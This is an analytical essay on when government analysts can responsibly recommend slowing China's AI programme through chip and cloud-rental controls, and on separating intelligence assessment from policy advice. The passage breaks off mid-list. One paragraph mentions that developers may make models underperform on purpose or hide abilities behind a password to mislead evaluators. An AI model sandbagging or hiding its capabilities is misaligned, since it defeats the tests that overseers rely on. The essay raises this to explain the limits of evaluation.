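# When government analysts can responsibly recommend slowing a rival's AI programme

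## The question and the people who face it

Governments have long tried to hold back their rivals' weapons and technology programmes. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to do this to China's AI programme, chiefly by restricting the advanced chips that China can buy. A *slowing measure* is any act by one state meant to delay or limit another state's AI programme, from a licence requirement on chip sales to the bombing of a data centre. The officials who advise on such measures seldom see the rival's programme directly. They work from trade records, satellite pictures, company announcements and test scores. Much of this evidence is months old, and the rival has reasons to mislead them.

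Suppose a minister asks whether to stop a rival's companies from renting chips in third countries that they are barred from buying. Washington faced that question in 2026. Chinese firms could not buy the American chipmaker Nvidia's best processors, but they could lawfully rent time on them in Malaysia or Thailand. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on standard tests as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within weeks, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), enforcement officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, began to map where Chinese firms were renting. In November the administration issued a rule against large rentals. *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the bureau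 did not say how much computing power China was getting this way.

Outside researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power Chinese firms rent. They measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, puts the total at about 1.03 million units, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range. The lower bound, 670,000 units, covers the rentals that public reports reveal. The upper bound, about 9 million, is roughly all the computing power for hire worldwide. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves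 Chinese firms, and none would say.

This spread matters a good deal to the minister. ChinaTalk's middle estimates for the rest of China's computing power, from chips bought legally, smuggled or made at home, add up to about 1.8 million units. Ending the rentals would therefore remove a quarter of China's computing power on ChinaTalk's lowest estimate of them, half on its highest, and more than four-fifths at King's ceiling.

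The minister's question goes to two kinds of analyst. An *intelligence analyst* assesses foreign facts and prospects for decision makers and does not choose policy. A *policy analyst* compares options and recommends one. American rules keep the two jobs separate, but answering a request like this one requires both.

### What there is to observe

*Compute* is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Training* produces a model by using software to adjust billions of numerical settings, called *weights*, until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and their models are called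 *open-weight models*. Users can run these models on their own machines, and nobody can revoke their access. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes much of the models' appeal to this. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time.

An AI programme is harder to assess by satellite than a missile base. The base sits in one place, the armed forces own it, and an analyst can learn much of what a minister wants to know from repeated satellite passes. Satellites can also find the buildings an AI programme uses. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They put its power capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts, and its computing capacity at less than a tenth of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee,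 the largest AI data centre in the world. That finding is solid, and it should calm anyone who fears that China is about to outbuild the United States. But satellite images don't show who uses the servers. Cottier and Bye inferred the AI role of the campus partly from Huawei's descriptions of the servers, and they think many different customers probably use the place.

Rented chips are harder to track, because the data centre is in another country and serves any paying customer. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 leading Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave China's Tencent access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. Journalists and researchers happened to learn of these cases. A customer who wants to stay hidden can split a job across several sites or rent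 through a shell company, and cloud firms generally say they do not look at what their customers run. The evidence on smuggled chips is thinner still. Epoch AI, a research group, based its estimate on indictments and press investigations, including a Bloomberg report suggesting that a Singaporean cloud firm had imported tens of thousands more chips than it had in its Malaysian data centres.

Even with a correct count, analysts could not be sure what the chips are for, since two careful writers disagree about their main use. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips. Tan's account is more plausible, because the heavy data traffic in a training run is between chips at the same site,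 so the distance to Beijing matters little.

Analysts also have to assess models that no outsider has seen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what a government would have to know to measure a lead over China. The list includes the quality of Chinese models, domestic chip output, the money and research talent at each company, and the odds that Chinese projects obtain the weights of American models. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development, and they think racing for a lead is a mistake. They explain that testing Chinese models can mislead, because a developer can make a model underperform on purpose or lock its better abilities behind a password, and no known test establishes the most that a model can do. People are harder to track than buildings, but one sign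 that Barnett and Scher would have governments watch for is experts who drop out of public view or stop publishing.

A "national AI programme" can also cover several efforts with different goals, though the phrase suggests just one. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that some Chinese companies talk about matching human intelligence across the board, but that policymakers and most of the industry care more about cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in physical machines. An adviser who reports that "the programme" is six months behind has to say which effort is behind, and on what test.

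### The measures, from mild to severe

The order below is rough. Negotiated limits are hard to place because the rival agrees to them, but they reach further into both countries' laboratories than any measure listed above them.

| Measure | What the state does | How reversible it is | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding its own models and chips | Tightens security at domestic laboratories and data centres | Easy to relax; a model that has already leaked stays out | Domestic developers |
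| Export controls | Requires a licence to sell chips or chipmaking tools to the rival | Quick to lift in law; the rival's own chip industry keeps what it gained meanwhile | Chipmakers and the rival's buyers |
| Blacklisting firms | Restricts sales to named companies | The state can take a name off the list | The named firms and their suppliers |
| Limits on remote access | Restricts the renting of chips to the rival's firms | Quick to lift in law; lost customers may not return | Cloud companies and the countries that host them |
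| Investment and talent restrictions | Stops its investors from funding the rival's laboratories, or specialists from moving between the two countries | Money can return fast, people less so | Investors, researchers and universities |
| Negotiated limits | Agrees with the rival to cap or halt some development | Either side can withdraw; neither recovers the lost time | Developers on both sides, and people who wait longer for the benefits |
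| Cyber sabotage | Secretly damages the rival's software, data or equipment | The rival can repair; the attacker cannot take the attack back | The rival, then whoever suffers from spillover or reprisal |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres, chip plants or power supply | Irreversible for the dead, and slow to rebuild | People at the sites, and both populations if war follows |

Export controls on chips are, on paper, among the most reversible measures a government can take, but their effects are much harder to undo. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Between the announcement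 and the repeal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.

Tan reports the argument that Washington can cut off China's access to American cloud computing only once, because Beijing would then push harder to make its own chips and the threat of a cut-off would no longer give Washington leverage. An official who recommends a cut-off may also be making next year's assessment worse. American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese developers who rent from those providers may be revealing something about their work, though nobody outside government can say how valuable that information is.

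Days before the November rule, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected new curbs, according to three unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A leaked recommendation could set off a similar rush and temporarily leave the rival with more compute than before.

Slowing a rival's AI programme often harms people the minister was not thinking about. After the November rule, sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly told smaller cloud firms that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule applies only above a threshold, so the sellers went further than the law required. Retaliation spreads the harm further. When the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries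 of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response to that and partly in response to American tariffs. By Tan's figure, China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American arms manufacturers need.

### Four claims in one recommendation

"China has nearly caught up, so we should close the rental market" sounds like one judgement with a reason attached. It contains four:

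- **Stage:** the rival's programme has reached a certain point.
- **Threat:** a programme at that point threatens a certain harm.
- **Effect:** the measure would reduce that harm.
- **Worth:** the reduction is worth what the measure costs.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. Kimi K3's test scores are good but limited evidence of the stage Moonshot's programme has reached, and they do not establish how the company got its compute. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and also of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Renting remote access would have been legal, and the two routes call for different remedies.

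Test scores provide almost no evidence of threat, because a model can do well on tests without anyone having put it to a harmful use. No one can choose a measure against a harm until it has been named. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions still need chips on the spot, while rented chips are enough for training frontier models or for intelligence analysis. If the minister fears drones that pick their own targets, a ban on chip rentals would affect the training behind them but not the chips on board.

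To judge a restriction's effect, analysts need evidence about how the rival would respond. A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented chips might smuggle some, buy Huawei's, rely more on *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), or fall behind. Analysts cannot tell which from last July's test scores. Deciding whether the restriction is worthwhile also requires someone to weigh the harm avoided against lost sales, angry host countries and magnet shortages, which is partly a matter of values.

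People often argue about stage and treat the rest as following from it, probably partly because stage is easier to measure. Scores come out within days of a model's release, while the effect of a chip rule may take years to show and is hard to separate from everything else that happened. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on the contest between the United States and China is an example. It describes an American lead that may not last and sketches two versions of 2028. In one, governments tighten controls on compute and disrupt distillation, and democracies hold a commanding lead. In the other, they fail to build on the lead or loosen the controls, and China competes near the frontier. These scenarios illustrate a belief about what controls achieve but do not test it. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, which is a reason to ask for evidence of what the controls achieve, though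 it does not make Anthropic wrong.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described two camps that disagree about US controls on China's AI, though both can look at the same Chinese models and the same American lead in compute. One camp, in which Rhodium places Anthropic, holds that AI systems may soon build their own successors, that whoever gets there first could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States must therefore tighten controls now. The other, around Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, regards self-improving AI as one more step in ordinary progress and expects tighter controls to speed China towards self-reliance. Because they disagree about how serious the threat is and what controls would achieve, a better estimate of where Chinese models stand today would do little to change either side's mind. Rhodium adds that each camp discounts the downsides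 of its own preferred path, so neither gives much attention to whether slowing China would be worth it.

Another shortcut is to argue that, for consistency, a government that bans the sale of a chip should also ban its rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) relies on this reasoning when it says the November rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions. The point is fair, but it justifies a ban on rentals only to the extent that the ban on sales is justified. If the ban on sales does little to reduce the harm, extending it to rentals makes the policy more consistent but may not make it more useful.

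Different officials are responsible for the four claims. The intelligence analyst handles the claim about stage and much of the claim about threat. The policy analyst handles the claim about worth, though the minister has the final say. The claim about effect belongs clearly to neither analyst, because it depends both on how the rival's government and companies would respond and on how well the minister's own agencies would enforce the rule.

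## Who may recommend, and who may only assess

American intelligence analysts may explain what a slowing measure would probably do, but they may not urge anyone to adopt it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, binds all of them to this limit in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203. Under the directive's independence rule, analysts' judgements "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy."

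The same directive also tells analysts to be useful. Their reports should address matters that concern the customer, meaning the official who reads them, and should cover "prospects, context, threats, or factors affecting opportunities for action". An opportunity for action is something the customer's own government could do, so describing only the rival is not enough. In the rental case, an analyst may write that Chinese laboratories would probably replace some of the lost capacity with Huawei chips, and that Malaysia would object, but may not say whether Washington should issue the rule.

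When judging whether a measure would slow a rival's AI programme, an intelligence analyst can assess the rival's response but not the Commerce Department's enforcement, because intelligence agencies study foreigners.

An analyst can easily slip from assessing into recommending without using the word "should". For example, an analyst who lists three ways a measure could fail, and no way it could succeed, has advised against it.

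### Why keep the two jobs apart

The usual argument for separation has three premises:

1. People who advocate a policy read the evidence selectively.
2. Customers know this, and discount what advocates tell them.
3. The choice belongs to elected officials, who answer for it.

The argument concludes from these premises that the people who assess should not recommend. Each premise is partly true, but the third supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

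A team that has already recommended closing the rental market has a motive to believe the next report of Chinese firms hoarding chips. But people can be biased without favouring any policy. Jack Davis, who taught analysis at the CIA, collected officials' complaints about its analysts in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. One complaint was that analysts, like everyone else, notice what they expect to notice, and delude themselves if they think claiming objectivity exempts them. At a 2003 discussion recorded in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Intelligence and Policy* (2004), a former policymaker said that analysts lean towards pessimism because they get more blame for missing a bad event than for predicting one that never comes. An analyst with no opinion about chip controls could overstate China's progress for that reason alone. Separating assessment from recommendation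 is still worthwhile, but it removes only one motive for slanting the evidence.

Policymakers discount unwelcome findings from neutral analysts too, so the argument that neutrality earns a hearing is weaker. Davis mentions a senior official who complained that any assessment critical of an administration initiative amounted to policymaking, because Congress could use it to deny funding. In the 2003 discussion, one participant expected policymakers to be more sceptical of intelligence that hurt their position. Another ranked an official's aims in a bureaucratic fight and put the national interest fourth, after control, power and the official's own goals.

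Neutrality does make an assessment usable by people who disagree. Rhodium Group described two camps, one for tighter controls and one against. Each would dismiss the other's count of China's rented chips, but both might accept a count from an office with no position on the rule. Davis reports a related complaint from Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, that a confident single answer to an uncertain question becomes a weapon for one camp, whereas every camp can use a set of alternative readings.

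Officials have reminded analysts that when a judgement proves wrong, the president calls in the policymaker, not the analyst. That is a good reason to leave the decision to policymakers, but it doesn't justify barring analysts from recommending a course of action, since ministers take recommendations every day from unelected policy analysts.

There are two good reasons to limit intelligence analysts to assessment. A recommendation also depends on things like cloud companies' lost sales and the Malaysian government's patience, which an analyst who has spent ten years on Chinese laboratories knows little about. The analyst also holds secret evidence that the minister's other advisers may be unable to check, so the analyst's recommendation would carry extra weight regardless of its quality.

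### How close to stand

Separating analysts from policymakers can make their work less useful. Sherman Kent, a historian who became the CIA's chief of estimates, set out the dilemma in a 1949 book. Analysts who get too close to policymakers lose their independence of mind, but those who stay too far away never learn what policymakers need. Davis recounts in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* that the agency's analysts later made independence a central professional value, and that those who kept their distance found that officials ignored assessments that did not help them do their jobs.

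Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s and later the whole agency, wanted analysts much closer. Unless intelligence officers are "down in the trenches with the policymakers", he argued, they cannot supply anything relevant or timely. Several reviews in the 1990s took his side. A Council on Foreign Relations task force thought irrelevance arguably a bigger problem for analysts than politicisation. A commission under the former defense secretary Harold Brown agreed with a witness who had told it that an analyst in no danger of being politicised is probably not doing the job. (The witness was Davis.)

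Gates's own career is a reason for caution. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting assessments of the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration. He denied it and the Senate confirmed him, but other analysts had stopped trusting the assessments, which shows the harm that closeness to policymakers can do even if the accusation was unfair.

Davis proposed a middle course he called action analysis. The analyst identifies plausible initiatives and evaluates each in cost-benefit terms, and the policymaker chooses one and takes responsibility for it. Davis compared the analyst to a football scout, an analogy he borrowed from Douglas MacEachin, another head of CIA analysis. The scout studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan the game, and does not try to predict the score.

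On the rental question, an analyst following Davis would consider several options, such as no action, a reporting duty for cloud firms, a ban above some threshold and a complete ban. For each, the analyst would estimate how much compute Chinese firms would lose, how soon they could replace it and how Beijing might retaliate. The analyst would not recommend an option.

To compare options in "cost-benefit terms", though, somebody has to decide how many dollars of lost sales a month of Chinese delay is worth, and whoever decides that has very nearly chosen the option. An analyst who adds everything up into a single score is therefore making a recommendation. Analysts can avoid this by leaving each result in its own unit (months, chips, dollars, chances of a rare-earth embargo) and letting the minister decide how to weigh them. Done this way, Davis's middle course seems right, and it gives the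 minister much more than a description of the rival would.

Davis also defined an assessment as politicised if its author deliberately distorts facts or judgements to support or oppose a policy, or if the work is so conspicuously careless that it has the same effect. By this definition, an official can ask analysts to look at the evidence again or answer a different question without politicising their work. Participants in the 2003 discussion thought analysts should rewrite questions that take a conclusion for granted. Asking "How far would a rental ban set China back?" assumes that it would, so a fairer question is "What would Chinese firms do if they could no longer rent?"

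Britain separates assessment from policy differently. One participant in that discussion described the British system as open but coordinated. The agencies brought their conclusions to the Joint Intelligence Committee, which a policymaker chaired, and only the committee's agreed judgement went to policymakers. In the American system, each agency may reach its own view and brief anyone it likes on it. A 1996 American task force admired the British model because policy officials took part in the assessment from drafting to approval.

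Joint assessment gives the minister one answer, on a question that policy officials helped to frame, and it stops departments from picking whichever agency agrees with them. Its weakness became clear in 2002, when the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons with the committee's authority behind it. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that the government had wanted a document to support its policy, and that this had strained the committee's normal standards of neutral assessment. The American agencies got the same weapons wrong under the competitive system, but the State Department's intelligence bureau could record its disagreement about Iraq's nuclear programme. For a subject as poorly observed as China's AI programme, the chance to record a dissent is probably worth more than the convenience of a single answer.

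### Whether an assessment can be free of values

This assumes that analysts can finish the factual work without deciding how much anything matters. Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1950s under the name *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner opened the modern debate with *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We ask for much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work, even if they don't notice.

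An intelligence analyst is in the same position. Suppose the analyst must judge whether Chinese laboratories could train frontier models without rented chips. Wrongly concluding that they could may lead the minister to drop a measure that would have worked, while wrongly concluding that they couldn't may lead the minister to anger several friendly governments for nothing. By Rudner's argument, nobody can decide how much evidence to require without comparing how serious those two errors would be.

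Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people act on it, without accepting or rejecting any hypothesis themselves. He added that scientists cannot properly weigh how serious a mistake would be, because they do not know how others will use the result. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a mistake would matter much more if it went to children.

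Davis gives an example from intelligence work that illustrates Jeffrey's point. When analysts call something unlikely, he writes, they usually mean the odds are about three to one against it, and they are ready to move on to the next question. An official with an agenda may think a one-in-four chance is well worth pursuing. Neither is wrong about the probability. But an analyst who drops the subject has decided for the official that one in four is too small to matter. Jeffrey would have the analyst report the figure and let the official decide whether to move on. Directive 203, which requires analysts to state how likely they think an event is, largely follows his advice.

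Rudner anticipated this answer. He wrote that anyone who reports a probability of one in four accepts the hypothesis that one in four is the right figure, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief is the same as accepting a hypothesis, and he seems to have been right on that narrow point.

Heather Douglas made a better objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which is that scientists make value judgements before they have any probability to report. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver in different years counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling the borderline slides cancerous tends to overstate the danger, and calling them harmless tends to understate it. Any probability later calculated from the counts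 depends on that choice.

Estimates of China's compute involve many borderline judgements. An analyst estimating the number of smuggled chips must decide whether a single press investigation of a Singaporean cloud company is reliable enough to include. Leaving it out risks an underestimate and including it risks an overestimate, and the analyst cannot tell from the evidence which error to prefer.

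In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but may never replace evidence. By that standard, an analyst may count the doubtful shipments because missing real ones would be the worse mistake, but not because a high number would help the case for controls.

Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that experts can always hedge. They can give a wider range or two conditional answers, such as one chip count if the doubtful shipments were real and another if they were not. This works for three or four large choices, and analysts should do it, but a real estimate also contains hundreds of small ones, and no minister will read them all. Analysts can still follow the independence rule, since they can assess without preferring a policy, but the stronger claim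 that a careful assessment contains no value judgements does not hold. In practice, analysts should find the few choices that change the answer and tell the customer how they were made.

### Four jobs and their duties

Intelligence analysts are only some of the people who give a minister evidence about a rival's AI. Directive 203 does not bind the others in the table below, but most of the reasons for it apply to them to some degree.

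| Role | Main work | May they recommend a slowing measure? | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Judges the state of the rival's programme and how the rival would respond | No, but they may compare what each option would achieve | Leaning towards the known view of a superior |
| Technical evaluator | Tests models and reports what they can do and how far to trust the tests | Only outside the test report, and labelled as opinion | Treating a test score as evidence of a threat |
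| Export-control official | Drafts and enforces rules, and decides on licences | Yes, it is part of the job | Assuming that a rule works because it exists |
| Outside researcher | Gathers and publishes open evidence | Yes, if they disclose their funding and aims | Choosing evidence to suit a cause |

Technical evaluators have the most to lose by overreaching, because their authority comes from their tests, and a test of a Chinese model provides no evidence about Malaysian politics or Nvidia's sales. They should speak freely about the test itself, including the chance that a developer has hidden what a model can do.

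Export-control officials have to make recommendations, and they often also produce the estimates behind them. An official can get some of the benefit of separating assessment from recommendation, without a second agency, by writing down the estimate before drafting the rule and having somebody outside the team check it.

Outside researchers may argue for whatever they like, provided they are as open about their aims as Barnett and Scher are, so that readers can take those aims into account. A minister's policy analyst can use their work if it separates findings from advocacy clearly enough that someone who rejects the advocacy can still use the findings.

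### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

In October 2026 President Trump gave one person the job of both assessing and recommending when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton had been director for two months. ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) gives his background as a federal prosecutor, a securities regulator and a private lawyer.

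The White House AI czar has a policy role. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the task force would have to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (Political Wire, 2026).

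The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers at that meeting. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force's leaders had warned AI companies that week not to delay reporting incidents, and one of the leaders is to build a system for such reports. Clayton took on a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives had signed in September.

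Little of this concerns China directly. But Clayton said the president wanted a group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence", and nobody can tell whether the United States leads without assessing China, which the agencies Clayton oversees do. If they find that China has drawn level, that will reflect badly on a group meant to keep the lead. If they find a wide gap, that will weaken any proposal the group justifies by Chinese competition.

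Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that Clayton's early reviews in Washington were mostly positive, as the chairman tried to get AI companies to behave responsibly under existing law. In December, Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, argued that the force should be used to win, in an article listed as RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). There is also a respectable argument for the arrangement: a chairman who sees all the intelligence is less likely to make policy in ignorance of it, which is what Gates wanted, and any other chairman would also have brought a department's interests.

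The double role does not break the letter of Directive 203, which governs analytic products and does not bar the director from a policy post. William Casey is a partial precedent, since he sat in Reagan's cabinet and pressed for his own policies while running the CIA. The complaints against Gates date from those years. The risk is that analysts who know what their director is trying to achieve may soften a finding without anyone asking them to, and it has little to do with Clayton's competence or good faith. A chairman from the Commerce Department would bring interests too, but would not supervise the people who write the assessments.

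The directive gives analysts a remedy if they think a superior has distorted a judgement, but it is weak in this case. They must normally complain within their own agency first, and may then go to an ombuds, who hears such complaints in confidence. The ombuds works independently, but belongs to Clayton's office and reports to one of his deputies. That office may also be shrinking. An official told Axios in June that Trump wanted the acting director, Bill Pulte, to wind it down as far as possible before Clayton arrived (*Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence*, 2026).

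Clayton could easily take two precautions. He could have a deputy with no part in the task force approve assessments of China's AI programme. He could also make sure that dissenting agencies' views reach the White House along with the majority's, as the directive already requires when the differences are significant.

### Pressure on analysts

Recent events give analysts reason to wonder whether such precautions would hold. In the spring of 2025 the administration was deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law, arguing that Venezuela's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, concluded that the government probably did not direct the gang's operations in the United States. The New York Times reported emails in which Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national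 intelligence, asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS" (the director and the president). The council kept its conclusion. In May Gabbard dismissed its acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office described the dismissals as a step against the politicisation of intelligence.

Both sides appealed to the independence rule, and Davis's definition helps to choose between them. Kent was entitled to ask the council to look at the evidence again, and analysts should expect such requests, but he was not entitled to ask for changes to protect the president from embarrassment, because that has no bearing on whether the judgement was true.

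Other episodes are harder to interpret. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 older reports withdrawn or revised because he considered them politically biased. That could be enforcement of the independence rule or a warning to analysts about which subjects to avoid, and an outsider would have to compare the reports with their evidence to know which. When Trump made Pulte acting director of national intelligence in June, Democrats feared that he would use sensitive intelligence against the president's rivals, according to Michigan Public's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence* (2026). That fear was about what he might do, so it does not count as a case of pressure.

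The episode closest to the minister's question concerned Iran. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they had been obliterated. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which soon leaked, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a matter of months. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Hegseth gave no detailed reason, so the link to the assessment is an inference, though Senator Mark Warner drew it at once and accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test. The assessment was early and could have been wrong, but it estimated how long a measure had delayed a rival, which a minister will also want to know about the chip rules.

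## How an assessment differs from speculation

An assessment differs from speculation in how its author reached the conclusion and whether a reader can follow the reasoning. A confident guess may not deserve a minister's attention, even if it turns out to be right. The Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts had only a few days to estimate the damage in Iran, and an estimate made that fast can be wrong and still deserve attention.

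### Information, assumption and judgement

ODNI requires analysts to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. Information is what the sources supply, such as a satellite image, an intercepted call or a company's accounts, though Directive 203 does not formally define it. The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgements as conclusions that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions.

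In the rental question, the information is that a Shanghai start-up used about 2,300 Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The assumption is that other Chinese firms rent in much the same way, and the judgement is that Chinese firms can rent enough chips abroad to train frontier models. If the assumption is wrong, the judgement may be wrong too, but the fact about Indonesia is still true. If all three are written in the same tone, a minister cannot know which one to question.

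Analysts must openly state any *linchpin assumption*, an unproved assumption on which the whole judgement depends, and explain what happens to the judgement if it is wrong. They must also say how close each source was to the events, how old its information is, what motives or biases the source may have, and whether the rival could have planted it.

Jack Davis cared more about how well analysts defend what they write. In 1995 Davis, in *Defining The Analytic Mission*, proposed a scale with four levels:

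- **Facts** are verified information, such as an event or a measurement.
- **Findings** are expert knowledge drawn from organised information, for example that something is increasing or has taken on a pattern.
- **Forecasts** are interpretations or predictions that rest on facts and findings and come with a clear argument.
- **Fortune-telling** is any judgement that its author has not adequately explained and defended.

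Both forecasts and fortune-telling can turn out to be right or wrong. An analyst with ample data and careful reasoning is still telling fortunes, in Davis's sense, if the reader cannot see the data or the reasoning. A veteran official described such judgements to him as "the tablets handed down by the intelligence priesthood". Davis wanted the CIA to put more effort into facts and findings, because the officials he interviewed preferred to draw the final conclusion themselves.

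*Speculation* is a claim about what could be true that no available information makes more likely than its alternatives. It looks like fortune-telling until someone asks for the reasoning. An author can fix fortune-telling by showing the reasoning behind it, but an author who is speculating has no reasoning that supports the claim.

### How likely, and how sure

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ran from one in five to four in five. Directive 203 is meant to prevent this. When analysts state a likelihood, they must use one of two sets of seven terms, each tied to a range:

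| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0 and 100 per cent. Some of its bands are wide: "unlikely", for example, covers both 21 and 44 per cent. An analyst with good grounds for saying 40 per cent would do better to add the figure.

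*Likelihood* is how probable the event is. *Confidence* is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Suppose a report reads, "We have high confidence that Chinese laboratories are unlikely to replace their rented chips within a year." A hurried minister will take this to mean that the laboratories almost certainly won't. The analyst meant that there is a 20 to 45 per cent chance that they will, and that the evidence for this range is good. The analyst can remove the ambiguity by using two sentences: "Chinese laboratories are unlikely to replace their rented chips within a year. We have high confidence in this judgement because we have production records from the main chip plants."

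Confidence also indicates how much new evidence might change a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, and ten more tosses will hardly change that estimate. Someone who knows nothing about a rival's laboratory might also say 50 per cent, but one good source could move that estimate to 5 or 95 per cent. A minister may therefore have more reason to wait for further evidence in the second case than in the first.

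### A working test

Davis taught a method called linchpin analysis for questions with a lot of uncertainty. Analysts pick out the factors that will probably drive the outcome and state their working assumptions about each. They then defend those assumptions with findings and argument, and finally describe what could prove them wrong and what the early signs would be. Much of this is now in Directive 203, and together they suggest a test that a minister can apply in a few minutes. The author of an assessment can name:

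- the **sources** behind it, with their strengths and weaknesses;
- the **linchpin assumptions** that hold it together;
- the **alternatives**, meaning other explanations or outcomes that the evidence allows;
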